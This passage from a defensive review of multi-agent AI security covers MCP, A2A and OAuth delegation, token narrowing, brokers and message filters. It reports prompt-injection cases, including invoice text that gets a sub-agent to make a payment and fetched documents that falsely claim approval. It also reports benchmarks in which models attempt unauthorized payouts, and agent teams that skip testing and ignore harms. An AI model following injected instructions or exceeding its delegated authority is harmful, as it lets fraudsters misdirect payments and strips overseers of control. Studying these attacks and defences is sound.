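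Teams made less safe choices than single agents with every model, but the size of the gap varied widely. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The test set included 28 patients with sepsis, so the team's program missed about 16 or 17 more of them. The gap was about 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1, and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

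Part of this pattern reversed in another task, where the agents built a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the same team on a different task.

To find out why the gaps arose, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model check the transcripts for whether any agent had done each of three things: tested the finished program on real data, noticed the harm, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often. In the sepsis task, these behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap, and adjusting for them reduced it from 24 points to 4. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent looks after its own part and leaves the safety of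 the whole to someone else.

Each coder could reasonably assume that the manager or another coder would test the finished program, much as the two people who handled the payment at Don Hinds may each have relied on the other to check it. Too much trust doesn't fully explain the problem, since each agent may do exactly what it was asked. Agents that freely changed each other's work would create other risks.

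The explanation has limits. The model that read the transcripts knew how safe each program had turned out to be, which could have influenced its judgement, although it had to quote evidence for every behaviour it recorded. In the recommender task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. All the models came from Anthropic. Goals that can't both be met may also exaggerate differences that would be small in ordinary work. In ten consulting tasks, the gap was clear with Opus 4.1 but smaller with most of the newer models.

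### Older models and scripted settings

The three experiments in which agents passed harmful instructions to each other used models from July 2025 or earlier, so their percentages aren't a reliable estimate of the risk in a current product. The market tests suggest that by late 2025 some newer models had become much better at ignoring obvious manipulation. But Aligning AI Teams tested more recent models than the attack experiments, and its most capable model had both the largest gap and the smallest. Models that get better at refusing suspicious requests therefore may not get better at checking another agent's work.

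Some of the settings made attacks easier than they would be in a well-run company. Lupinacci and colleagues gave most of their agents full terminal access without human approval and only brief standing instructions about security. They also placed the hidden text where the agent was likely to retrieve it. A sandbox or a human check on each command could have stopped many of these attacks.

The arrangement is still realistic for coding tools, where agents often run commands, read documents written by strangers and hand work to sub-agents that haven't seen those documents. The results apply less to customer-service systems that pass on the whole conversation and give the specialist agent only a few narrow tools.

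The experiments probably understate the danger in other ways too. Lupinacci and colleagues used the same six prompts on every model, whereas a criminal can study one product and keep adjusting the attack. A criminal can also repeat an attack. One that works only 5% of the time has about a 92% chance of working at least once in 50 independent attempts, and a fraudster can easily send 50 invoices. The real chance would be lower if the attempts tended to fail for the same reason, or if someone noticed the early failures and blocked the sender.

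## Inspections of agent frameworks, protocols and registries

Experiments measure how often a particular attack succeeds against a particular model, and the results can change with every new model. Inspecting the software around the model shows whether anything stops a harmful request once the model has made it. This is a narrower question, but the findings stay valid for longer.

An inspector can trace a request through the source code of one version of a framework, from the model's output to the tool, and establish whether that version checks requests against a policy by default. But the framework's code doesn't show what checks developers have added in their own products. A company's payment tool might refuse unknown accounts even if the framework doesn't check requests.

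A specification is weaker evidence because it describes what software ought to do. In technical standards, "must" marks a requirement, "should" marks a recommendation that developers can set aside for good reason, and "may" marks an option. A product can therefore fully comply with a specification but lack a protection that the specification only recommends. Scans of live servers and marketplaces show what people have deployed, but only the parts visible from outside.

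### Four threats and eight requirements

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, assume that an attacker completely controls what an agent's model writes. A system passes their test only if the agent still can't exceed the authority that someone delegated to it. They consider four threats:

- An attacker misleads an agent into misusing authority it legitimately holds, making it a confused deputy.
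- A thief steals a token and uses it elsewhere.
- Injected text leads an agent to acquire or use permissions beyond its task.
- An attacker takes over a sub-agent that has more authority than its part of the work requires.

The paper derives eight requirements from these threats and applies them to MCP's authorization rules of July 2026 and to LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three frameworks for building agents. By default, the frameworks met none of the requirements and stopped none of the threats. MCP met some requirements and partly addressed token theft. The paper rates MCP twice, once beside the frameworks and once beside other security standards, and the two ratings differ on three requirements.

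| Requirement | MCP, rated beside frameworks | MCP, rated beside standards |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent's authority traces back to a person's approval | Partial | Partial |
| Each hop can only narrow authority | Absent | Absent |
| A stolen token doesn't work for the thief | Partial | Partial |
| Credentials expire quickly | Full | Full |
| Keys and secrets change automatically | Partial | Absent |
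| Revocation promptly reaches every point of enforcement | Partial | Absent |
| A tamper-evident record covers every privileged action | Absent | Partial |
| Software outside the model enforces the limits | Partial | Partial |

The disagreements don't change the overall result, but they show how much judgement goes into such ratings. The full mark for quick expiry is also generous, because MCP only recommends short lifetimes.

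The second comparison covers nine standards, including MCP. None meets all eight requirements. None fully provides revocation or a complete record, so a developer who combined all nine would still need to add the missing parts of both.

Of the systems they examined, Dantuluri and Sundi ran only LangGraph. They built a working LangGraph program, replaced the model with a script, and observed that a tool carried out a request outside the agent's task. They inspected the code that runs tools in CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP specification. The script made the LangGraph test repeatable, but the test can't measure how often a real model would make such a request.

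They also built a simple system in which every agent shared one broad token and the model decided which actions to allow. All four attacks succeeded, which was almost certain in advance because the model's judgement was the only safeguard and the test assumed the attacker controlled the model.

Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents, and their paper proposes an authorization broker that addresses all four threats. They therefore have an interest in setting demanding requirements. They acknowledge that none of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system, so a score of zero means that developers must supply the protection themselves. The paper's findings about the frameworks are easier to trust than its choice of requirements, because the frameworks' code is public and the paper names the versions it covers.

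### Permission to use a tool and permission for one payment

As support, Dantuluri and Sundi cite an independent audit from two months earlier, Mellafe Zuvic's *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026). It covers LangChain together with LangGraph, another framework called LlamaIndex, and a toolkit that connects agents to the payment company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic distinguishes deciding which tools an agent has from deciding whether a specific request to a tool should go ahead. All three products handle the first decision, but by default none checks the values in a request against a policy before carrying it out.

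The frameworks can check the form of a request, such as whether an amount is a number, but this can't distinguish a fraudster's account number from a supplier's, because both have the same form. Stripe's toolkit lets a developer restrict which actions an agent takes and give it a key with limited permissions. Within those limits, the toolkit passes on whatever amount or customer the model supplies. Stripe's servers may apply further checks, which the audit didn't cover.

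To confirm his reading of the code, Mellafe Zuvic sent LangChain a fixed request to redirect a simulated merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain carried out the request, and a companion test on LlamaIndex gave the same result. He published his test code, so others can repeat the tests.

The two studies overlap only on LangGraph, so the audit doesn't independently support the findings about CrewAI and AutoGen. The audit also examines a single agent calling a tool, with no delegation. Mellafe Zuvic, too, proposes his own control, so he has a similar interest in showing a gap.

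His paper does provide evidence of how often models make unauthorized requests, which can't be determined from code. It summarises a benchmark of 27 models in which the attack presented a harmful action as a necessary part of the user's task. Fifteen flagship models attempted the action in 19% of trials on average, and twelve cheaper models in 60%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for GPT-4o mini.

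In a simulated payment service, two of the cheaper models each attempted an unauthorized payout in all ten trials after receiving a message that imitated business email compromise. The test was small, but it resembles the fraud at Don Hinds Ford more closely than the market simulation did. It also suggests that a missing check matters most where a company uses a cheap model for routine payments to save money.

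### What MCP specifies about authority

MCP ties each token to one server, so a token stolen from the email tool in the invoice example would fail at a payment server. A token stolen from the payment server would still work there, because it is a bearer token.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) states that the servers that issue access tokens should give them short lifetimes, but it sets no maximum. A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen access token. Clients that also receive a refresh token keep their own access, because they can exchange it for new access tokens.

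Authority is harder to trace when an MCP server has to call another service. If the payment server has to contact the bank, for example, it must not forward the agent's token, so it needs a separate one from the bank's issuer. MCP does not forbid the second token from permitting more than the first, and it has no standard record linking both tokens to the finance manager's request. The payment server could therefore receive a token for paying one supplier and use its own much broader token at the bank.

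The July 2026 revision mainly strengthened a different link, between a client and the server that issues its tokens. For example, Model Context Protocol (2026) lists a new rule that a client must not reuse its credentials with a different issuer. Tigera, a security vendor, reviewed the draft revision in *MCP's Auth Hardening* and concluded that the changes fix real problems but leave agent identity, delegation, audit and the authorization of individual requests outside the specification. That agrees with Dantuluri and Sundi's reading, although Tigera also has products to sell.

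These rules apply only to servers that clients reach over the web, and even there authorization is optional. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, a server that runs as a program on the user's computer should take its credentials from that computer's settings. The issuer chooses the scope and lifetime of those credentials. A developer's coding agent may therefore use MCP without any of these protections.

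### What A2A specifies about authority

A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* leaves more to developers. It requires an agent to authenticate every request it receives, but lets the agent decide what each caller may do under its own policies. The agent may base that decision on the skill requested, the action involved or the scope of an OAuth token.

When an agent pauses a task to request approval or a credential, the specification by default requires the agent to receive the credential through a separate channel, which avoids the exposure Ghumare warned about. If the parties agree to send the credential through the chain instead, the specification recommends making it usable only by the agent that requested it.

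It is less clear what an approval permits. If the payment agent pauses because a supplier's account is new, and the finance manager approves, the approval might cover one payment or every later payment to that account, and it might last an hour or a year. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that A2A deliberately leaves the scope, duration and revocation of such approvals undefined. A working draft does forbid agents from treating the pause itself as permission, or from assuming without further rules that a credential covers later messages in the same task.

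Leaving these questions open lets organisations with different security systems use the same protocol. But two agents can then comply with A2A and still interpret the same approval differently, as Alice and Bob did with Carol's message in Christianson's example.

A2A messages also have no standard field for the operation the sender wants. An MCP request names a tool, so software between the agent and the tool can block "make payment" and allow "check balance". The receiving A2A agent works out the operation from the text of the message. An agent's card can list the permissions each skill requires, but the request doesn't identify the skill, so a filter between two agents can't allow or block it by name.

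AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the sender declares the operation. The declaration could narrow what the receiver allows but not expand it, because otherwise a dishonest sender could claim extra authority. AGNTCY promotes its own identity service for agents, but anyone can confirm that the public specification has no field for this declaration.

| Question | MCP, July 2026 | A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
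| Who decides what a caller may do? | The server, guided by the token's scope | The receiving agent, by its own rules |
| How long does authority last? | Short lifetimes recommended | Undefined for approvals during a task |
| Must authority narrow at each hop? | No | No |
| Does a request name the operation? | Yes, by tool | No |

A complete record of who delegated authority to whom would not show where an agent's information came from. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) recommends tracking both and comparing them whenever an agent uses a tool. In the invoice example, authority passes correctly from the manager to the payment agent, but the account number comes from a stranger's document. Checking only the token would let the payment through, while also checking the source of the account number could stop it.

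### Live MCP servers

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined servers that anyone on the internet can reach. They found 28,715 candidates through two search engines that index online devices and services. They sent each one an MCP greeting, and 7,973 answered as live MCP servers.

About 41% of the servers let anyone use their tools without authentication, 30% used OAuth, and 29% relied on a fixed token or key. Each client has to store that secret, often for a long time. The 29% indicates how common such secrets are, but it isn't the share of servers that leaked one.

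False positives hardly affect the 41% share of open servers. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 servers and found one that wasn't an MCP server. Even if the true error rate were 5% and every error fell among the open servers, the share would still be about 37%.

Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers, meaning those without authentication. Most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records from a company's internal system. If, for illustration, four in five of the open servers were demonstrations and all remaining servers, open or not, were in real use, then 12% of the servers in real use would lack authentication. This shows how much the headline figure depends on servers that nobody uses for real work.

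Duplicates also affect the count. In a subset of 1,118 servers that advertised a way for new client programs to register themselves, 387 were redundant, for example because one organisation ran several copies. Another 32 required no authentication, although the scan had classed them as using OAuth. These errors have opposing effects on the result, so the true share could be higher or lower than 41%.

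The researchers could fully test only 119 servers, about 5% of those using OAuth. All 119 had at least one flaw, with 325 flaws in total. This result may not hold for every MCP server using OAuth, because the test covered only servers that allowed automatic registration, and flaws in that feature affected 97% of them. Strict access controls kept the researchers out of another 316 servers, which may have been better protected than average.

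Chains of authority are also common in practice. Of the 119 servers, 81 used a second service on the user's behalf, and MCP doesn't require authority to narrow in this arrangement. The scan couldn't cover servers on private company networks or on users' own computers.

### Agent skills

The largest skill scan that Li and colleagues cite, published in January 2026, covered 42,447 skills and found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1% of them. The vulnerabilities fell into four groups: prompt injection, data theft, excessive privileges and supply chain risks.

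A skill can be vulnerable because a careless author gave the agent too much access, and a malicious skill can be written to look harmless. The 26.1% is therefore not an estimate of how many skills are malicious, or comparable with the 1,184 malicious skills attributed to ClawHavoc.

Excessive permissions are especially hard to count because the skills standard doesn't require a binding statement of what a skill needs. A scanner can detect that a skill reads a password file, but there is no declared limit to show whether it should. A skill for deploying software may need that access, but one for formatting documents shouldn't. The plugins that OpenAI offered for ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 were easier to assess, since each could perform only the operations it declared and OpenAI reviewed them before publication. The major skill marketplaces, by contrast, require no security review.

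False positives matter most when the thing a scanner looks for is rare. Suppose 1% of the 42,447 skills were malicious, and a scanner caught 90% of them but also flagged 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 2,480 skills, of which only about 380 would be malicious. That is 5.8% of all skills, almost six times the true share. Checking a random sample of the flagged skills by hand would reveal the false positives, and checking a sample of the unflagged ones would show how many malicious skills the scanner had missed.

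Unused listings distort the figures in another way, because a scan normally gives every listing equal weight. The share of listings with flaws overstates the risk to a typical user if most flawed skills have no users, and understates it if attackers succeed in promoting their skills. The malicious skill on skills.sh reached more than 1.7 million reported installations, yet in a scan of 42,447 skills it would count as one listing, or about 0.002% of the total.

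## Tests of designs that limit delegated authority

In the plain version of the invoice chain, the payment agent holds a bearer token for the company's bank account, so anyone who steals the token or misleads the agent can pay whomever they like. A safer version gives each agent its own token, which permits only that agent's part of the work, is useless to anyone else and expires within minutes. Most of the components for such a chain have existed for years, and in 2026 several groups combined and tested them.

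### A token that names each agent

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can trade one token for another, and distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Suppose an agent sends a bank a request on behalf of a finance manager. With impersonation, the new token names only the manager, so the bank can't tell that an agent is acting. With delegation, the token names the manager as its subject and the agent as its actor.

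Suppose the company runs a token server that the bank trusts. A payment could then go through five steps.

1. The manager logs in and approves a limited task. The server gives the assistant a token with the manager as subject and the assistant as actor.
2. The assistant obtains a separate token for the invoice-reading agent, which reads the invoice and returns the details.
3. To pay, the assistant sends the server two credentials: its own token and one that identifies the payment agent.
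4. The server checks the request against its policy and issues a new token. The manager is still the subject, the payment agent is now the actor, and the assistant's name is nested inside as an earlier actor.
5. The payment agent presents the new token to the bank.

The manager is the subject of all three tokens in this example, and the limits are illustrative.

| Holder | Actors, latest first | Where the token works | What it permits | Lifetime |
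|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Assistant | Token server only | Obtaining tokens to read invoices and to make payments of up to $10,000 each and $50,000 in total | 8 hours |
| Invoice-reading agent | Invoice-reading agent, assistant | Invoice store | Reading invoice 1047 | 5 minutes |
| Payment agent | Payment agent, assistant | Bank | One payment of up to $9,800 to one account | 2 minutes |

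Ordinary OAuth scopes are too coarse for the table's second-to-last column. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope for reading files doesn't specify which files can be read, for what purpose, how many times or until when. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can add the details of a single transaction if the bank supports it.

The standard also leaves much of the safety to the token server, which may issue a narrower token than the one it receives but doesn't have to. A request can accidentally widen access, because asking for several permissions at several services covers every combination. An agent that needs to read supplier records and write to a payment log might ask for both permissions at both services. If the server granted this request, the agent could also rewrite the supplier records.

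The bank can see that the assistant was involved, but the standard treats earlier actors as "informational only" and forbids the bank to use them in deciding whether to pay. A company that wants to block any payment requested through the supplier's agent therefore has to do so at the token server. The assistant's token can help by listing who may act for the manager next.

Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note in their draft *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard has no common rules for preserving and checking the list of actors over several exchanges, and they propose six ways to do it. McGuinness (2026) finds in another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent agents acting for users across organisations. A single company with one token server can build the chain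 above without waiting for either draft.

### Narrowing a token without the issuer

Token exchange involves the server at every hop. A macaroon, a type of token introduced in 2014, lets the holder narrow it alone. The method relies on HMAC, a standard function that turns a key and a piece of text into a short code from which nobody can recover the key. The issuer has a secret key *K* and computes the first code from the token's identifier:

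s₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

Each restriction, called a caveat, then produces a new code, with the previous code as the key:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, first caveat), s₂ = HMAC(s₁, second caveat)

Suppose the assistant holds a macaroon with the caveat "at most $10,000" and the code s₁. It adds "invoice 1047 only" and gives the payment agent both caveats and the new code s₂. To remove the second caveat, the payment agent would need s₁, which it never received and can't work out from s₂. It can still add a third caveat. The bank starts from *K*, recomputes the codes and accepts the token only if the last one matches the code in the token and the payment satisfies every caveat.

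But the bank needs *K* to do this, and anyone who has *K* can create new tokens. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) therefore builds on Biscuit, a format that uses public-key signatures. Each holder adds a signed block, and the bank can check the signatures without being able to forge them.

The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) adds identity lookup for agents and rules for carrying these tokens over MCP and A2A. A token's first block sets the permitted tools, a spending limit, an expiry time and a maximum number of delegations (three by default). Each later block must record who delegated to whom and why, and can only narrow the earlier limits. In Prakash's example, an orchestrator with a $5.00 limit gives a research agent $0.50, and the research agent gives a temporary sub-agent $0.10. The sub-agent spends $0.03 and records this in a final block.

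These spending limits apply to each token separately, and the service that checks a token doesn't add up what other tokens have spent. In the invoice chain, a $10,000 limit on each token would still let twenty payments of $9,800 through. To enforce the $50,000 overall limit, the token server or the bank has to keep a running total. It would then stop the sixth payment, which would raise the total from $49,000 to $58,800.

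Prakash tried six kinds of misuse 100 times each. AIP rejected all 600 attempts, and ordinary signed tokens rejected 400. The ordinary tokens didn't catch agents delegating more times than allowed or giving no reason for a delegation, because they have no field for either. The comparison therefore shows that AIP has extra features, but gives little evidence of how it would fare against someone looking for flaws in it. Repeating the same fixed check 100 times also adds little evidence.

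### Stolen and revoked tokens

A thief can use a stolen bearer token even if its permissions are narrow. To prevent this, the issuer can bind the token to a cryptographic key that only the intended agent has, and the service can require proof with each request that the sender has the key. Someone who copies the token from a log or a database can't use it without the key. This could have protected the tokens that Drift stored for its customers, unless the thief had also found the keys in the same systems.

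When Dantuluri and Sundi tested this limit on their own design, a stolen token worked if the attacker could also present the victim agent's identity. Token binding would probably not have stopped the ConnectWise attacker, who had the credential the backup application used to prove its identity.

Revoking a token doesn't automatically revoke the tokens issued from it further down the chain, because the token exchange standard creates no lasting link between them. Unless the server links them itself, the payment agent's token stays valid after the assistant's token is revoked. In the example, the payment agent's token expires after at most two minutes.

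Each token can carry the identifiers of all the tokens it was derived from, so that a service can refuse it if any of those tokens is on a revocation list. Dantuluri and Sundi's design refused a token whose parent they had revoked. However, every service needs an up-to-date list, so it has to contact a server often or accept some delay before a revocation takes effect.

Prakash mostly avoids revocation by using tokens that last less than an hour. That lifetime may be acceptable for searching public web pages, but a payment agent needs its token for only one call.

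### The broker

Dantuluri and Sundi combined these ideas in a broker, a program that stands between agents and their tools. At each delegation, the broker issues a narrower, short-lived token bound to the receiving agent, and only that agent can delegate it further. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token without using a language model and logs the call.

The main test used 2,000 random scenarios in a simulated environment with 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and a resource. In each scenario, an attacker took over one sub-agent. With a shared bearer token, the sub-agent could always reach all 8,100 actions. With the broker, it could reach only the actions in the task it had received, an average of 1.5.

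Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that the ratio between those numbers isn't very informative. If the environment had 81,000 actions, the ratio would be ten times larger, but the broker wouldn't protect any task better. The broker's important property is that a sub-agent's reach depends on its task and doesn't grow as the company adds tools.

That result also follows almost directly from the design. If a program correctly enforces a list of one or two permitted actions, a compromised agent can take only those actions. The test shows that about 160 lines of code do what their authors intended. The same two people wrote the attacks and the defence, and they haven't released the broker, so outsiders can't try to break it. The broker resisted 11 attacks on its own design and rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens, but a skilled attacker would look for a mistake in the code instead of guessing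 tokens. The tests didn't involve a language model, and the authors haven't yet connected the broker to any of the frameworks they inspected.

They also report that the broker stops confused deputies. It checks the token's signature, whether the token has been revoked, who is presenting it, and whether the action is within the token's limits. It doesn't check why the agent is acting, so it can stop a confused agent only when the attacker wants something outside the agent's permissions.

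### A compromised reviewer

In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker controls the agent that reviews actions before they happen, a safeguard many companies would add. Their system had a supervisor that passed tasks along in a fixed order, a researcher that fetched documents, a validator (the reviewer) that approved or refused each task, and an executor that carried it out on a database of 1,000 real email records from the collapsed energy company Enron. The team wrote 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, and ran the set three times.

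The first attack replaced the validator with a program that approved everything. Without further protection, the executor carried out all 72 unsafe requests. When each action required a signed, single-use token for that task and permission from a separate policy program, the executor carried out none of the unsafe requests, although the validator still approved every one.

Safin and colleagues tested each protection alone to find out which had worked, against an attacker who also had the key for signing tokens. The token alone made no difference, because the attacker could sign valid ones. The policy program alone blocked every unsafe action. These tests used a single run of the 60 tasks, but the logic doesn't depend on the sample size. A valid signature also failed to protect LiteLLM in October 2026, when its own release system signed the malicious version.

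The perfect score is weaker evidence about the policy itself. In the main test, the policy program used the same labels that the researchers used to decide which tasks were unsafe, so it had little chance of getting one wrong. The researchers then wrote a list of the actions each kind of resource allows, without using the labels, and got the same result. But they also wrote the tasks, which covered only 13 types of action. An accounts department would find it much harder to write a list that allows every honest payment and blocks every dishonest one.

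In the second attack, the researcher fetched a document falsely claiming that someone had already approved the task. The document never led the validator, which ran on Google's Gemma 4 model, to approve an unsafe task, but it did lead the validator to refuse 53 of 108 legitimate requests. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the company could have stopped about half of its legitimate work this way, and the authorization checks did not prevent the refusals.

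Safin and colleagues then added an observer, another call to the same model, which removed claims of earlier approval before the validator saw them. Wrongful refusals fell to 8 of 108. The validator also let through 3 of 72 unsafe requests, but the policy program blocked those three. The false claims were blatant, so the observer might do worse against a subtler attack. The combination still illustrates a sensible division of work, in which a language model helps prevent legitimate requests from being refused and ordinary software decides what is allowed.

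### Filters that judge messages

Some designs rely much more heavily on judging messages. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents A-Trust, which scores each message between agents for accuracy, logic, relevance, bias, clarity and quality of writing. A-Trust measures how strongly different parts of a small Llama model attend to the message and uses simple statistical models to turn those measurements into scores, rather than asking a model to rate the message. It blocks a message if any score crosses a threshold.

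He et al. tested A-Trust in teams of four agents, up to three of them malicious. The results below are for physics questions in teams with three malicious agents, where every agent could message every other.

| Attack | Success without A-Trust | Success with A-Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Making the team refuse the question | 97.2% | 28.4% |
| Rewriting agents' role descriptions to cause errors | 75.7% | 52.4% |
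| Inserting errors into agents' messages | 77.4% | 54.2% |
| Spreading misinformation | 69.8% | 49.1% |
| None (share of wrong answers) | 39.6% | 46.3% |

The first result is below 25% in the paper's text but 28.4% in its table. The three attacks that cause errors count as successful when the team gives a wrong answer, and the team got about 40% wrong even without an attack, so A-Trust removed more than half of the errors the attacks added. But when there was no attack, A-Trust blocked about 15% of messages, and the team gave more wrong answers than it did without A-Trust.

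This is a good result for a team with a malicious majority, where voting would fail. It is less promising for the invoice chain, because a well-made false invoice is relevant, clear, fluent and consistent, with only the account number wrong. A-Trust was also least reliable at scoring accuracy. On the data He and colleagues used to set the thresholds, it flagged a third of the messages that had no factual error, so they added a second model that checks doubtful claims with Google Search, which is unlikely to turn up a supplier's bank account number.

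A-Trust can also keep a record of each agent's messages and remove the agent if more than 80% of them over the last 20 questions look bad. In the tests, this caught every malicious agent and removed no honest ones. But those malicious agents misbehaved constantly. A fraudster who takes over a supplier's mailbox may need only one false message after years of honest ones, and the developer of postmark-mcp published fifteen clean versions before a malicious one. He et al. argue that A-Trust would also catch attackers who behave well at first to build trust, but they didn't test this.

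The A-Trust team also thinks attackers are unlikely to tailor messages to the system because they can't see its scores. That seems optimistic, since the team published its code and data and A-Trust runs on a freely available model. An attacker could build a copy and test messages on it.

Narrowed tokens and message filters fail in different ways. A narrowed token blocks a $50,000 payment however convincing the message is, but it doesn't detect a false account number. A filter might catch a strange message that requests a permitted payment, but miss a better-written one. A company can use both, as long as it doesn't loosen the tokens because it has a filter.

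### Signed payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) limits purchases through signed documents called mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so the user approves purchases on a separate screen that must run on ordinary software without a language model.

A purchase needs two mandates. The checkout mandate shows the seller that the agent may buy the items, and the payment mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for them. The seller signs the final order, and the payment mandate includes a digital fingerprint of that order, so the agent can't get approval for one order and pay for another.

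If the user is present, they approve the final order. If not, they sign an open mandate in advance that sets conditions such as a maximum price. The agent later signs a closed mandate for a particular order, and the seller and payment companies check that it meets the user's conditions. The open mandate names the agent's cryptographic key, so nobody else can use the mandate. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish.

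AP2 also forbids an agent from using an open mandate for a second order unless the first was rejected. It is up to the agent to follow this rule, and AP2 assumes the agent may be dishonest, so a payment company would be wise to check for reuse too.

In the invoice chain, an AP2 mandate could replace the payment agent's token at the last hop. AP2 is for shopping, so the company would have to adapt it to supplier invoices. The mandate wouldn't cover the earlier hops, because delegation from one shopping agent to another is outside the current specification.

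If someone disputes a payment, the mandates and receipts show what the user and each company saw. Fortune objects in the headline of *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) that this doesn't help when an agent buys something the user didn't approve. The objection is fair for a purchase that meets all the user's conditions but still isn't what the user wanted, but too harsh for one that breaks those conditions, since the seller and payment companies should reject it.

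### Paying a forged invoice with a valid token

That objection applies to every token in this section. If a fraudster puts a false account number on an invoice, the assistant requests a token for one payment to that account. The token server correctly limits the permission to that payment, and the bank pays the fraudster.

Narrowing an agent's authority does stop some attacks that start with an invoice. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user authorises an agent only to summarise invoices. One invoice contains text requesting a payment, and the orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The sub-agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. A token that only allowed it to read invoices would have prevented the payment. The objection concerns companies that want their agents to make payments, for which a token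 can only limit the loss. In the example, a fraudster with twenty false invoices would get $49,000 instead of $196,000.

One defense is to check the recipient. The assistant's request would name the supplier but not the account, and the token server would take the account number from the company's supplier records, so the false number on the invoice would have no effect. Prakash lists misuse within an agent's permissions among the problems AIP doesn't address, but this change puts the forged payment outside those permissions, where AIP or a broker can block it.

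The fraudster would then try to get the records changed, so an agent that reads email shouldn't be able to edit them. A recipient check also wouldn't stop a real supplier from overcharging or the company from paying a bill twice. A list of paid invoice numbers would catch exact duplicates, and matching invoices to purchase orders would catch some inflated ones.

A supplier could also sign its invoices, as AP2 requires sellers to sign orders. An attacker who controlled only the supplier's mailbox then couldn't change the account number without invalidating the signature. But suppliers would have to start signing, and customers would need a reliable way to learn each supplier's key. An attacker who reached the supplier's invoicing system, as intruders reached SolarWinds' build server, could still get a valid signature on a false invoice.

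New suppliers and real changes of bank details need to be confirmed through a second channel, such as the phone call to a known number that exposed the false emails to Schultz. An agent could start this check by asking an employee to call or by sending a request to a contact in the company's records. The reply has to reach the token server without passing through the mailbox or the model that read the invoice. Otherwise a hijacker could answer the request, as the hijacker in Columbro's mailbox did when the office manager at Don Hinds emailed her confirmations.

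The last safeguard is human approval. Surapani and colleagues suggest matching the check to the risk. An agent could read low-risk material using a token with narrow permissions, with its access logged. For medium-risk actions, a server would check both the user's and the agent's permissions. A person would have to approve each payment, deletion, external message or change of permissions. But a bare account number tells the approver little, as the WhatsApp demonstration showed with a phone number. A more useful approval screen would show that the account is new, that the last fourteen payments went elsewhere, and that nobody has phoned the supplier.

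### Delay, fatigue and lost flexibility

Checking a token takes almost no time compared with running a language model.

| Check | Reported time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Dantuluri and Sundi's broker, one decision | 2.6 microseconds | One laptop |
| AIP, one delegation between two agents | 2.35 milliseconds | One computer, ten runs |
| VotalAI's commercial content filter, one full check | About 190 milliseconds | The company's own figure |
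| A-Trust, one message | 0.41 seconds | Research test |
| Asking GPT-4o to rate a message | 11.7 seconds | Same research test |

The first two figures exclude the time to reach a remote token server. If each exchange took 50 milliseconds, three would add 0.15 seconds. In Prakash's test, the two agents' models took about 2.7 seconds, so the chain would be roughly 5% slower. Reliability is probably a bigger concern, because if every hop needs the token server, all the agents stop when it fails.

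Human approval is much slower and gets worse with use. Surapani and colleagues warn that asking too often leads to fatigue and to broad "remember my approval" settings, which restore the wide permissions the tokens were meant to remove. Suppose a company pays 600 invoices a month and each approval takes two minutes. Approving them all would take 20 hours, and the approver would soon learn that nearly every request is harmless. If the company required approval only for new or changed accounts, and these made up 3% of invoices, the 18 approvals would take 36 minutes, leaving enough time to phone each of those suppliers. The other 582 payments would rely on the supplier records being right.

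Lost flexibility is the hardest drawback to measure. A token for exactly $9,800 is no use if the supplier adds a late fee, and a token for one invoice doesn't let the agent open the contract that would explain a discrepancy. The agent then has to request more authority, and the assistant or a person has to decide whether the reason is genuine. A system called PAuth instead derives the permissions from the user's request. Surapani and colleagues caution that requests can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may include more than the user intended.

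They also argue that researchers should judge these designs by wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as by the attacks they stop. Safin and colleagues found that the token and policy checks caused no wrongful refusals in their 60 tasks. Prakash and Dantuluri and Sundi report only how well their designs block misuse, not how often an honest agent would lack a permission it needed. A company would want to know that before adopting either design, because staff who find the rules too slow tend to loosen them, as LiteLLM did just before its October attack.

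## Risk analyses of chains that cross organisations

The token designs work best when one company runs the token server and sets the rules for every agent in the chain. A supplier controls its own agent, so the customer can't narrow the agent's permissions, read its logs or switch it off. In 2026 several groups analysed what the customer can still do. Their advice is mostly expert judgement based on known failures and other people's experiments, and is largely untested.

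### Three tiers of shared governance

In their framework for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues sort systems by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

| Tier | Typical trust failure | Who can act | Where the deploying firm's reach ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | An agent accepts another's error or unauthorised request | The firm itself | At the edge of the system, which it fully controls |
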